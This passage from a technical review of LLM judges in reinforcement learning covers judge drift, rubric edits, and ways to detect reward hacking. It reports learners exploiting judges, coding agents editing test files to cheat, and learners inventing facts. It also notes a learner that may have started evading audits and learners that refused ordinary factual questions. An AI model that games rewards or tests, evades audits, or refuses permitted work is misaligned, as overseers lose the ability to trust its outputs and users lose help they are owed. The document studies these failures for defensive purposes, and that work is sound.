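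| Ma and colleagues | Every step | About 16 steps of comparisons | The teacher's answer wins |

Retraining the judge more often gives the learner less time to exploit an error. The frozen reward model in Hong and colleagues' experiment failed after about 120 steps, so retraining it every 500 steps would probably have been too late. The right interval also changes during a run. RACE's learner phases shortened from an average of 27 steps in the first half of training to 21 in the second, as the learner outgrew each rubric sooner. When Chen and colleagues replaced this flexible timing with a fixed schedule, the average benchmark score fell from 73.0% to 71.3%, and random timing did no better.

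Updating the judge more often helps only if the labels it learns from are good. Frequent updates correct the judge's errors sooner when the labels come from a rule-based checker, but they make it copy the learner's errors sooner when the labels come from the learner's own judgments. In *Co-rewarding*, a teacher that followed the learner slowly was more stable than the learner's current votes.

Memory keeps earlier corrections in force and makes the judge react less to the learner's latest change. The measured benefits are modest when the amount of data stays the same. They were slight in iterated RLHF and one to two points in Ma and colleagues' experiments. The benefit was larger in *EvoRS*, whose roleplay score fell by 3.3 points without the record of past revisions. Memory also preserves mistakes, because a mislabeled pair misleads the judge for as long as it stays in the pool.

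Even with faster retraining and older outputs kept in the training data, only outside labels can show that a confident judge is wrong. These labels do not have to be complete. Hong and colleagues' checker missed more than a third of correct answers and still prevented a collapse. But the labels do have to cover the errors that the learner is exploiting, which is easier to arrange for mathematics than for essays.

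The evidence for retraining the judge without outside labels comes from shorter or milder training. RACE's main results come after 500 learner updates, about when Shafayat and colleagues' self-voting learner peaked on its hardest training set before collapsing. Shi and colleagues stopped after two rounds and restarted from the original weights before continuing. These experiments also differ in models, tasks and algorithms, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the labels. A direct test would train the same learner on the same schedule, once with outside labels and once with the models' own labels, for long enough that a frozen judge would fail.

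## What if the judge changes for reasons outside the training run?

A judge can also change for reasons unrelated to the learner. The provider of a hosted judge may replace it with a new version, or a developer may reword its rubric. Even an unchanged judge can go out of date if its training data came from older models and the models it now grades have improved.

All three can look like progress or regression in the learner. Suppose a learner's answers average 600 points out of 1,000, and training improves them by 40 points by the original judge's standard. If a stricter version of the judge takes 100 points off every answer, the average falls to 540. If a more lenient version adds 100 points, the average rises to 740, and it would have risen to 660 even if training had made the answers 40 points worse. A reworded rubric can shift the average in the same way, and it can also change which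 answers score best. With an outdated judge, real improvement may look like a plateau because its scores don't reflect the improvement, and convincing mistakes may look like progress.

### New versions of a hosted judge

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared old and new versions of several hosted models on 977 practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian school-leaving exam. Each model scored every essay three times, from 0 to 1,000. In the table, agreement means quadratically weighted kappa, which, unlike correlation, can fall when a judge is uniformly too harsh or too lenient.

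| Old → new version | Change in average score | Correlation with human scores | Agreement with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.32 → 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.36 → 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 → 0.56 | 0.36 → 0.35 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 → 0.50 | 0.18 → 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.38 → 0.38 |

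All five shifts in the average were larger than chance would explain. After the change from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, students whose writing had stayed the same would have appeared to lose 133 points, about three quarters of a standard deviation of the human scores. The correlation improved slightly, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the drop.

Sunkavalli accessed all the models through one platform, so changes in that platform's serving software may have contributed to the shifts. The provider also withdrew access to Sonnet 4 during the study. A developer may therefore be unable to return to the old version or rescore answers with it for comparison.

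A newer version of a judge can be stricter or more lenient than the previous one. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had judges score machine learning research proposals. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on 48 test proposals and by 0.73 on a larger pool. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3. Giving both versions of a judge the same extra facts about a proposal did little to reduce the difference between their scores, so background knowledge probably does not explain it.

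*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found no significant difference in accuracy between successive releases of MiniMax, another hosted model. But two versions can be equally accurate and still give different verdicts. If a new version corrects 60 of the old version's mistakes and makes 60 new ones, 120 verdicts change and accuracy stays the same.

For training, the size of the average shift can matter less than how it is distributed. A uniform shift, such as 133 points off every answer, doesn't change GRPO's advantages as long as the same version of the judge scores the whole group. Suppose instead that a group has eight equally good answers, and the old version gives four of them 600 points each while the new version gives the other four 467. The first four get advantages of +1 and the others −1.

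Zhang and Yang distinguish a shift in the average score from two more serious changes. The new version of the judge may rank answers differently, in which case no adjustment to its scores can restore the old ranking. It may also stop distinguishing between answers. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals in the pool the same score, although it still wrote a specific explanation for each one. If each answer in a GRPO group of eight independently had a 93% chance of getting that score, about 56% of groups would have identical scores and provide no signal.

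The same Mistral version still distinguished good work from bad in a code-review test, so the failure depended on the task. Zhang and Yang's proposals were separate documents, so their results do not show how often a new version would reorder several answers to one prompt, which is what matters for GRPO and DPO.

### A reworded rubric

Developers often reword a rubric to make it clearer, then check that the judge still agrees with human labels on a benchmark. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) show in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that this check can miss a large loss of accuracy elsewhere. They kept the weights of the judge, Qwen3-14B, fixed and tested each rubric on both a benchmark and a target dataset from another source. In the worst case, on judgments of harmlessness, an edited rubric raised benchmark accuracy from 68.6% to 70.6% but lowered target accuracy from 82.6% to 54.7%.

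That rubric came from a search for harmful edits that would pass the benchmark check, so ordinary edits would probably do less damage. When the researchers optimised rubrics only for the benchmark, the change in target accuracy ranged from −4.7 to +2.4 points across four pairs of datasets. Rubrics generated without any feedback on performance, which may be closer to casual rewording, lowered target accuracy by 2.1 to 4.7 points, while benchmark accuracy rose slightly in all four cases.

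Reading the harmful rubrics might not have exposed the problem, because both people and language models tended to prefer them to the original in blind comparisons. A majority vote of three judges reduced the worst loss only from 27.9 to 25.7 points. All three followed the same rubric, which gave them a shared source of error.

The bias also passed into models trained on the judge's labels. Ding and colleagues tested this on two other pairs of datasets, where editing the rubric had lowered the judge's target accuracy by 9.5 and 7.1 points. For each pair, they used DPO to train one Llama-3-8B model on labels from the original rubric and another on labels from the edited one. DeepSeek-V3 then compared the two models' answers to target prompts. The model trained with the edited rubric won only 40.2% of comparisons for one pair and 41.7% for the other.

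Models trained only on benchmark prompts also did worse on those prompts, winning 43.1% and 33.7% of comparisons, even though the edits had not lowered the judge's benchmark accuracy. The benchmark tested the judge on a fixed set of answer pairs, but training used its verdicts on other pairs.

In one of the paper's examples, the edited rubric favoured shorter answers, and the trained model gave one-token answers where a brief explanation would have been better. A developer who scored this model with the edited rubric would probably see progress. The same risk applies to methods that deliberately revise rubrics during training, if they check the revisions only on a benchmark.

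### A judge trained on older models' answers

A fine-tuned judge learns from the answers available when its developers train it. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when such a judge grades newer models. The answers came from an older, weaker group of models, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of competition mathematics problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. Each test pair contained a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so the judge could not rely on differences in style between models.

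The table shows the percent accuracy of DPO-trained judges on questions they had not seen in training. A judge was marked correct only if it chose the right answer in both presentation orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Judge | Answers it graded | Trained on older models | Trained on newer models | Trained on older, then newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Older models' | 39.4 | 39.6 | 40.1 |
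| Llama-3.1-8B | Newer models' | 33.9 | 40.9 | 37.2 |
| Ministral-8B | Older models' | 56.4 | 57.2 | 55.3 |
| Ministral-8B | Newer models' | 54.9 | 59.2 | 54.8 |
| Mistral-24B | Older models' | 68.6 | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| Mistral-24B | Newer models' | 65.4 | 69.7 | 66.1 |

Judges trained on data from older models were less accurate on newer models' answers. Outdated training data was only part of the reason. The newer answers were apparently also harder to judge, since the same judges without fine-tuning did about 3 to 5 points worse on them. Comparing judges trained on different data on the same newer answers better measures the effect of outdated data. In that comparison, training on data from newer models improved accuracy by 4 to 7 points. It lowered accuracy on older models' answers by at most about 2 points.

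The last column shows continual training, in which a judge trained on older answers is then trained further on newer ones. Singh and colleagues conclude that this largely removes the advantage of training a new judge from scratch, but their raw accuracies are less favourable. On newer answers, the extra training raised the Llama judge's accuracy by about 3 points and the Mistral judge's by less than 1, and did not improve the Ministral judge's. All three remained about 4 points behind judges trained from scratch on newer answers. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1 point, so the smallest gains could be noise.

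Continual training took about 1,000 steps instead of 2,800. But with a smaller DPO $\beta$, which lets the judge move further from its reference model, two of the three judges became less accurate on newer answers than they were before the extra training.

New questions can lower a judge's accuracy more than new answers do. The Mistral judge trained on newer models' answers was right on 79.1% of pairs when it had seen the questions but not the answers in training, and on 69.7% when the questions were also new. That 9.4-point difference is about twice the judge's gain from training on newer answers. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge across many subjects, training on newer answers gave smaller gains of about 2 to 3 points with DPO.

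Singh and colleagues tested the judges without using them to train a learner. As with wrong labels in self-training, random mistakes by a judge would probably do less harm than consistent ones that a learner could exploit.

### Is it drift or noise?

A judge's verdicts can vary because of noise, which leaves the probability of each verdict the same, or because of drift, which changes those probabilities. Suppose a judge accepts a particular response with probability 0.7. When asked ten times each day, it accepts the response seven times on Monday and five times on Tuesday. This is weak evidence of drift, because an unchanged judge would have about a 15% chance of accepting the response five or fewer times out of ten.

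Even if the judge's provider had lowered the probability to 0.5, the same readings could not have confirmed it. A test at the conventional 5% significance level would need about 90 readings from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

Averaging more scores reduces noise but does not correct drift, because the average converges on whatever standard the current judge applies. In Sunkavalli's data, repeated scores for the same essay from the same judge had a standard deviation of about 43 points. The 19-point shift between Opus versions would be undetectable in a single pair of scores, but it was clear across hundreds of essays.

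Rankings also change by chance. Zhang and Yang found that when Qwen 3.6 replaced Qwen 3.5, 37% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. This was only 12 percentage points more than when the same version scored the proposals twice, so most of the turnover would have happened without the version change.

Checking a judge too often for changes creates false alarms. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested a common monitoring method that repeats a 5% significance test after every new observation. The method raised an alarm on 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed. Even 27 independent tests at that level would give the same chance of at least one false alarm. A monitor therefore has to limit the chance of error over the whole run. It also needs a fixed set of answers to show whether the judge or the learner has changed.

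### What a variation budget promises

The classical theory of changing rewards limits their total change over time. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses one of $K$ options and sees only the reward for that option. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, let each option's expected reward $\mu_t^k$ change from round to round, subject to a variation budget $V$:

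$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_k \left|\mu_{t+1}^k - \mu_t^k\right| \le V$$

The budget adds up the largest change in any option's expected reward from each round to the next. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a judge version that lowers every score by 133 points out of 1,000 uses 0.133 of the budget, whether the drop is sudden or gradual. Noise uses none of it, because the budget counts only changes in expected reward.

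Regret measures how much expected reward the learner loses compared with always choosing the option that is currently best. Besbes and colleagues show that the smallest worst-case regret a learner can guarantee over $T$ rounds is, up to a logarithmic factor in $K$, of order

$$(KV)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

The exponents come from a trade-off between keeping old data and discarding it. A learner that discards its data every $\Delta$ rounds loses about $\sqrt{K\Delta}$ in reward while relearning after each restart, or $T\sqrt{K/\Delta}$ in total. It also loses at most about $V\Delta$ in total from using outdated data. Shorter periods increase the first loss and reduce the second. The two are equal when $\Delta = K^{1/3}(T/V)^{2/3}$, which gives the formula above.

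If the total change is small compared with the length of the run, the learner can adapt fast enough for its average loss per round to shrink toward zero. With ten options and a total change budget of 1, the average loss is about 0.1 per round over 10,000 rounds and 0.01 over ten million, leaving out constants. If the budget grows in proportion to the number of rounds, the average loss may not shrink.

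A learner still needs to keep checking for changes when rewards are less noisy. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) shows that rewards with low noise take fewer samples to estimate, but an option the learner has stopped trying may still improve without the learner detecting it. Similarly, averaging a judge's verdicts on the learner's current answers would not reveal that a new version of the judge favours answers the learner has stopped giving.

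The guarantee is of little use when the learner causes the change, because it assumes that the learner's choices do not affect the sequence of expected rewards. If they do, different choices would have produced a different sequence, so regret no longer measures what the learner could have gained. The learner can also keep using up the budget. In the two-response example with $b = -0.8$, each full correction eventually reverses the judge's preference, so the total change grows with every round.

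Low regret can also be misleading. With $b = 0.8$, the learner ends up giving one of two equally good responses 98% of the time, because giving that response often has raised its score. The score gap changes by only about 0.3 in total, and the final regret is less than 0.01 per round, which is almost perfect by this measure.

Regret has the same limitation when the judge changes for outside reasons, because it measures success by the judge's current scores. A learner that quickly adapted to Ding and colleagues' worst rubric would have low regret but produce worse answers. The bound is also hard to apply directly to language models, since $K$ would be the number of possible responses.

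### Giving old labels less weight

Preference training involves the same choice between keeping old data and discounting it. Standard DPO gives old and new labels equal weight. If most of the labels date from before a change in preferences, it mainly learns the old preferences and treats the new ones as noise. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) proposes NS-DPO, a version of DPO that gives older labels less weight. NS-DPO outperformed standard DPO when preferences changed sharply and matched it when they did not change.

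Suppose each batch of labels loses 1% of its weight whenever a new batch arrives. A batch then counts half as much after 69 more have arrived, and all the batches together never carry more weight than 100 new ones. This lets the learner adapt faster, but the smaller effective sample makes its estimates noisier.

Discounting older labels helps if the newer ones are more accurate, as they would be after a provider fixes a faulty judge. After a harmful rubric edit, the older labels are more accurate, and discounting them makes the learner learn the new error sooner.

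## How can a training run detect that judge scores have lost their meaning?

A developer has to compare some of a judge's verdicts with an outside check to tell whether its scores still track quality. Signals that are easier to collect can show that something has changed, but most of them also have harmless explanations. Rescoring a fixed set of old responses helps show whether the change came from the judge or the learner.

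### Why new prompts are not enough

One check is to have the same judge score answers to prompts held out of training. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) used this check in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* when training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. On held-out questions, the trained model earned 71.7% of the available marks, compared with 26.1% for the starting model. They chose the final checkpoint by its held-out reward, which tracked training reward throughout the run.

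Testing a learner on held-out questions can reveal that it has only memorised answers to its training questions, but it can't rule out reward hacking, because a trick that fools the judge usually works on new questions too. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, learners also fooled the weaker judges on held-out problems.

Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and they had not measured the judge's agreement with people. But they tested the learner on four benchmarks with answer keys, and its accuracy rose by an average of 5.1 points. The largest gains came on two versions of GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions. The starting model scored about 25% on both, no better than guessing, so part of the gain could have come from learning to follow the answer format. The benchmark results suggest that the learner did more than learn to get higher scores from the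 judge, but they can't show how much of the 46-point rise in rubric reward came from better answers.

### Checking a sample of answers

If an answer key exists, a training run can use it to check the learner's accuracy throughout training, independently of the judge. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* used a key to label 256 of the learner's answers at every step, and kept those labels out of the judge-based reward. If the learner is right about half the time, one step's accuracy has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Averaging over ten steps, as the paper does, reduces this to about 1 point if the answers are independent. The paper also trained a control on random rewards, which shows how accuracy changes when the reward carries no information. Learners with informative rewards became more accurate than the control after about 20 steps.

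Without a key, people have to audit the answers. Suppose reviewers identify 200 wrong answers at each of two checkpoints, and the judge accepted 30% of them at the first and 40% at the second. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times 0.7}{200}+\frac{0.4\times 0.6}{200}}\approx 0.047$$

The rise of ten percentage points is therefore about 2.1 standard errors, just above the 1.96 that a conventional 5% test requires. Audits of this size would miss a real ten-point rise about 44% of the time, because chance can make the observed rise smaller than the real one. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 350 wrong answers per checkpoint.

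Repeated audits need larger samples. A developer who compares ten later checkpoints with the first can keep the overall chance of a false alarm below 5% by requiring a difference of at least 2.8 standard errors each time. Detecting the same rise 80% of the time then requires a sample of about 600 wrong answers per checkpoint.

Reviewers also have to read correct answers to find the wrong ones. If the learner is right half the time, finding 200 wrong answers takes about 400 reviews. At ten minutes each, that is 67 hours per checkpoint, and finding 600 would take 200 hours. If the learner is right 90% of the time, finding even 200 takes 2,000 reviews, or 333 hours. Reviewing only the answers the judge accepted takes less time and shows what share of them are wrong. That share rises if the judge becomes easier to fool or the learner becomes less accurate.

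Human reviewers make mistakes too, and a persuasive wrong answer may fool a hurried one as well as the judge. Reviewers should at least give their verdicts before seeing the judge's.

Questions that test for a known failure take less work to check. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked learners about 300 nonexistent studies, laws, towns and other things. The honest response is that the learner cannot verify them. The learners had been trained against small reward models that output a number, and another language model labelled their responses.

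A developer can ask the learner the same test questions at every checkpoint. Learners trained against a Qwen reward model invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, compared with 83% and 95% for the two starting models. Training against a Llama reward model reduced this to 17% and 30%, but those learners did not answer 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead. Such questions reveal only the failures that the developer thought to test for.

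### Did the judge change, or the learner?

An audit can show that the judge now accepts more wrong answers, but not why. To find out, the developer can keep the audited answers from the first checkpoint and have the judge score them again at every later checkpoint. The labels on these answers remain valid, so rescoring them takes only computation.

Suppose the judge accepted 30% of the learner's wrong answers at the first checkpoint and now accepts 50% of the latest wrong answers. The answers from the first checkpoint help separate three explanations for the increase.

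| Old wrong answers the judge now accepts | Latest wrong answers it accepts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | The learner's wrong answers have become more convincing to the judge |
| 50% | 50% | The judge has become more lenient |
| 40% | 50% | Both have changed |

The same method works for average scores. In the earlier example of a stricter hosted judge, the learner's average fell from 600 to 540 although its answers had improved. Rescoring the old answers with the new judge would have shown their average falling from 600 to 500, so the latest answers are 40 points better than the old ones by the new judge's standard. The run would still need an outside check to show whether the improvement is real.

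The fixed set should include several responses to each prompt, so the developer can see whether the judge's ranking of them changes. If the developer retrains the judge during the run, these responses must stay out of its training data.

A fixed set also can't show how the judge scores kinds of answer that the set doesn't contain. A reworded rubric might leave the old answers' scores unchanged but give high scores to a trick the learner has just found. This would look like a change in the learner alone. Adding newly audited answers to the old ones makes this mistake less likely.

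Scoring the latest answers with both the old and new judges would separate the two causes directly. This requires access to the old judge, which a developer can ensure by keeping a copy of an open-weight judge.

### Warning signs that need no labels

A second judge, unrelated to the first, can score the same answers throughout training. If only the first judge's scores rise, the model being trained may be exploiting an error that the second doesn't share. Wang and colleagues tracked responses that a Qwen reward model scored much higher than a Llama one. They set the threshold for this gap so that 5% of the starting model's responses exceeded it. During training, the share rose to 8.2%, even though these responses triggered an audit and a possible penalty.

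Continued agreement is weaker evidence, since Liu and colleagues' learners fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 with the same strategy.

The second judge can also look for cheating instead of grading quality. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents easy ways to cheat, such as editing the files that tested their programs. Compared with human review, a language model judge detected unambiguous cheating very well, and held-out tests added little. The experiment tested existing models, so it does not show whether the judge would still catch a model trained against it.

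A sudden jump in both reward and KL divergence accompanied the collapse of Shafayat and colleagues' self-voting learner. Slower failures may produce no jump. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, the training reward rose steadily for 600 steps, but quality, which they measured with two larger reward models, stopped improving around step 370. They calculate how much of the gain in training reward the larger models did not confirm:

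$$1-\frac{\text{gain in the outside score}}{\text{gain in the training score}}$$

This share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. Calculating it requires an outside score, so the training curves alone would not have shown the problem.

A learner whose answers to one question become less varied may have learned the right answer, but a learner that gives the same answer to many unrelated questions has probably collapsed. A program can count how often the most common final answer appears across all questions. This would catch a learner that always answers "0", but not one that writes varied and fluent wrong answers.

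Developers may also be able to look for signs inside the learner. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) proposes an internal measure of how far the learner has absorbed a flawed reward, intended to warn developers before hacking becomes visible. Across checkpoints, this measure tracked misaligned behaviour outside the training tasks.

### What tied scores and judge accuracy predict

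Tied scores within a group show that GRPO is losing information. If six of eight responses score 0.8 and the others score 0.6 and 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied. An increase in ties could mean that the responses are all good, all bad or nearly identical, or that the judge can't distinguish between them.

Random variation in the judge's scores also breaks ties, so having few ties is not necessarily good. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continued training of frontier models, therefore compares the spread of scores across responses with the judge's noise. Suppose scores within a group have a standard deviation of 1, and repeated scores for the same response have a standard deviation of 0.8. Stable differences between responses account for only 36% of the variance. *Thomson* uses this comparison as a quick first screen for new judge prompts and rubrics, but warns that it does not replace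 expert review or show that the scores are calibrated.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* tested how well such statistics predict a judge's usefulness for training, using two small Qwen learners trained on medical and science questions. The judge was either GPT-OSS-20B or the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The table shows the effect of three changes to how the judge gave its verdicts.

| Change to the judge | Effect on the learner | Effect on ties | Effect on judge accuracy |
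|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings from 0 to 10 instead of true or false | Better in 10 of 16 comparisons | Fewer tied pairs in all 8 settings | Depended on the judge |
| Verdict before explanation | Best of three formats in 12 of 16 | No consistent change | Best of three formats in 5 of 8 settings |
| All criteria in one call instead of separate calls | Better in 6 of 16 | More tied pairs in 7 of 8 settings | Lower in 7 of 8 settings |

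A judge could become more useful even as its accuracy falls. When GPT-OSS-20B gave ratings instead of true-or-false verdicts, its accuracy fell in all four settings, but the learners did better in seven of eight comparisons. The ratings separated responses that had tied under true-or-false verdicts.

Frequent ties were also an unreliable sign that a judge's scores had lost their meaning. On medical questions, GPT-OSS-20B gave every answer in a group the same score in 39% of the Qwen3-1.7B learner's groups when it gave only verdicts, and in 6% when it wrote an explanation first. The learners trained with these two formats still scored almost the same, at 0.323 and 0.321 on one test and 0.262 and 0.261 on another.

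Many differences between learners were small compared with the variation between runs. Three language models supplied the labels used to measure accuracy, and one of them, gpt-oss-120b, also graded the trained learners. The results therefore do not show which judge would lead to answers people prefer.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that a judge's accuracy did not exactly predict its usefulness for training. GPT-4o rated the learner trained with a compact judge based on Qwen3-1.7B above the one trained with an 8B judge that wrote out its verdicts. The paper recommends choosing a judge by the quality of the learner it trains, but that requires another way of grading the learner.

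Tie rates can also fail to show that a judge prefers something irrelevant. In *QUBRIC* (2026), a study of rubric-based training, a Claude Sonnet judge rewarded longer responses, so more of the trained learner's outputs reached the length limit. Tracking response length would reveal this with almost no extra work.

### Testing what the score depends on

Evaluator Stress Tests (*Findings of the ACL*, 2026) check whether a judge's scores depend on features that should not matter. Each test changes a response's form but not its substance, for example by removing formatting, and the judge scores it again. If the score falls sharply, the judge was rewarding the response's form.

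Suppose a learner's average score rises from 6 to 8 during training. With headings and bullet points removed, the early answers score 5.9 and the later ones 6.5, so formatting accounts for 1.4 points of the 2-point rise.

On language model tasks, the test had a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 78.6%, so about one warning in four was false and the test missed about one in five cases of hacking. Precision would be lower where hacking is rare. If half of the test cases involved hacking, these figures imply that the test flags 27% of cases without hacking. With the same error rates, if only 5% of cases involved hacking, 13% of warnings would be correct.

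The method grew out of *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), a study of games and simulated robots. The study reported 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall for six detectors that did not use these perturbations. The 2026 version gives the same figures for stress tests on these tasks, so those figures are weak evidence that the perturbations work. At least two of the original detectors also compared the reward with the true objective, which a developer often cannot measure for open-ended writing.

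In controlled tests, Shihab and colleagues reduced the frequency of hacking by up to 54.6% with changes that lowered performance by 9.1%. They found this trade-off harder to manage in practice because conditions changed, false alarms were harmful and agents adapted.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, such rewrites left most of the increase in unearned reward, meaning reward that the larger models did not support, unexplained. They used eight programs, each removing one feature, such as formatting, disclaimers or lists of resources. When a Qwen learner trained against a Qwen reward model, formatting accounted for 35% of the increase. But across four pairings of learner and reward model, all eight rewrites together explained only 6% to 30%, partly because some of their effects cancelled out. Longer answers explained some of the rest. Removing formatting also cannot reveal that an answer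 contains an invented fact.

### What to do after an alarm

Of the possible responses, stopping early takes the fewest resources. A small outside check can be enough to choose the stopping point, as Shafayat and colleagues showed with about 170 labelled problems. In Wang and colleagues' runs, stopping at the peak would have improved final quality by at most 0.1 standard deviations. They attribute the small drop after the peak to the KL penalty. In the run that peaked at step 370, stopping there would still have saved more than a third of the training.

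If the learner has already become worse, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint. If there are 15 saved checkpoints between the last good audit and the alarm, four audits would be enough to find where a steady decline began, with each audit testing the middle checkpoint of the remaining range. In iterated RLHF, learners restarted from their original weights did much better than those that continued from over-optimised weights. However, if the developer returns to an earlier checkpoint but keeps the same judge, training will still reward the learner for exploiting the judge's errors.

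Replacing the judge helps if the new one makes fewer exploitable errors. Wang and colleagues selected the highest-scoring of 64 responses and found that an average of 42% of the gain was unearned with reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons, compared with 17% for those trained on 80,000. Whether the reward model came from the learner's own family mattered much less. Related models scored the learner's responses about 0.1 standard deviations higher, but training did not detectably exploit them more than unrelated models. All the reward models learned from the same comparisons, so this result may not apply to judges whose training data also differ.

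There is better evidence for adding outside labels. Wang and colleagues audited a random share of responses during training. They replaced the reward for each audited response with a score from larger models, and subtracted a penalty if the original reward was much too high. The table shows how often two other language models preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's.

| Response to over-optimisation | Win rate |
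|---|---|
| No audit | 66.6% |
| Random audits of 2% of responses, large fine | 67.2% |
| Random audits of 5%, medium fine | About 71% |
| Random audits of 20%, small fine | 71.4% |
| Audits when two reward models disagree, medium fine | 73.1% |
| Penalty for long responses | 60.4% |
| Lower of two reward models' scores | 61.4% |

The random audits had the same expected fine, so these results favour frequent small fines over rare large ones. Penalising length and taking the lower of two scores both did worse than no audit.

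These audits were practical because models did them. Each run produced 307,200 responses, so auditing 5% meant about 15,000 checks, which would take people roughly 2,560 hours at ten minutes each. People can more easily supply a few hundred labels for monitoring than enough to change the reward throughout a run. Rentschler and Roberts found that a smaller number of labels can sometimes help too.

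Audits triggered by disagreement between the two judges had the highest win rate but used more checks than planned. Slightly too many responses fell just below the audit threshold, which could mean that the learner had begun to avoid audits, although the difference from random audits was not statistically clear. Random audits are better for monitoring because they estimate the judge's error rate across all answers, including errors both judges agree on.
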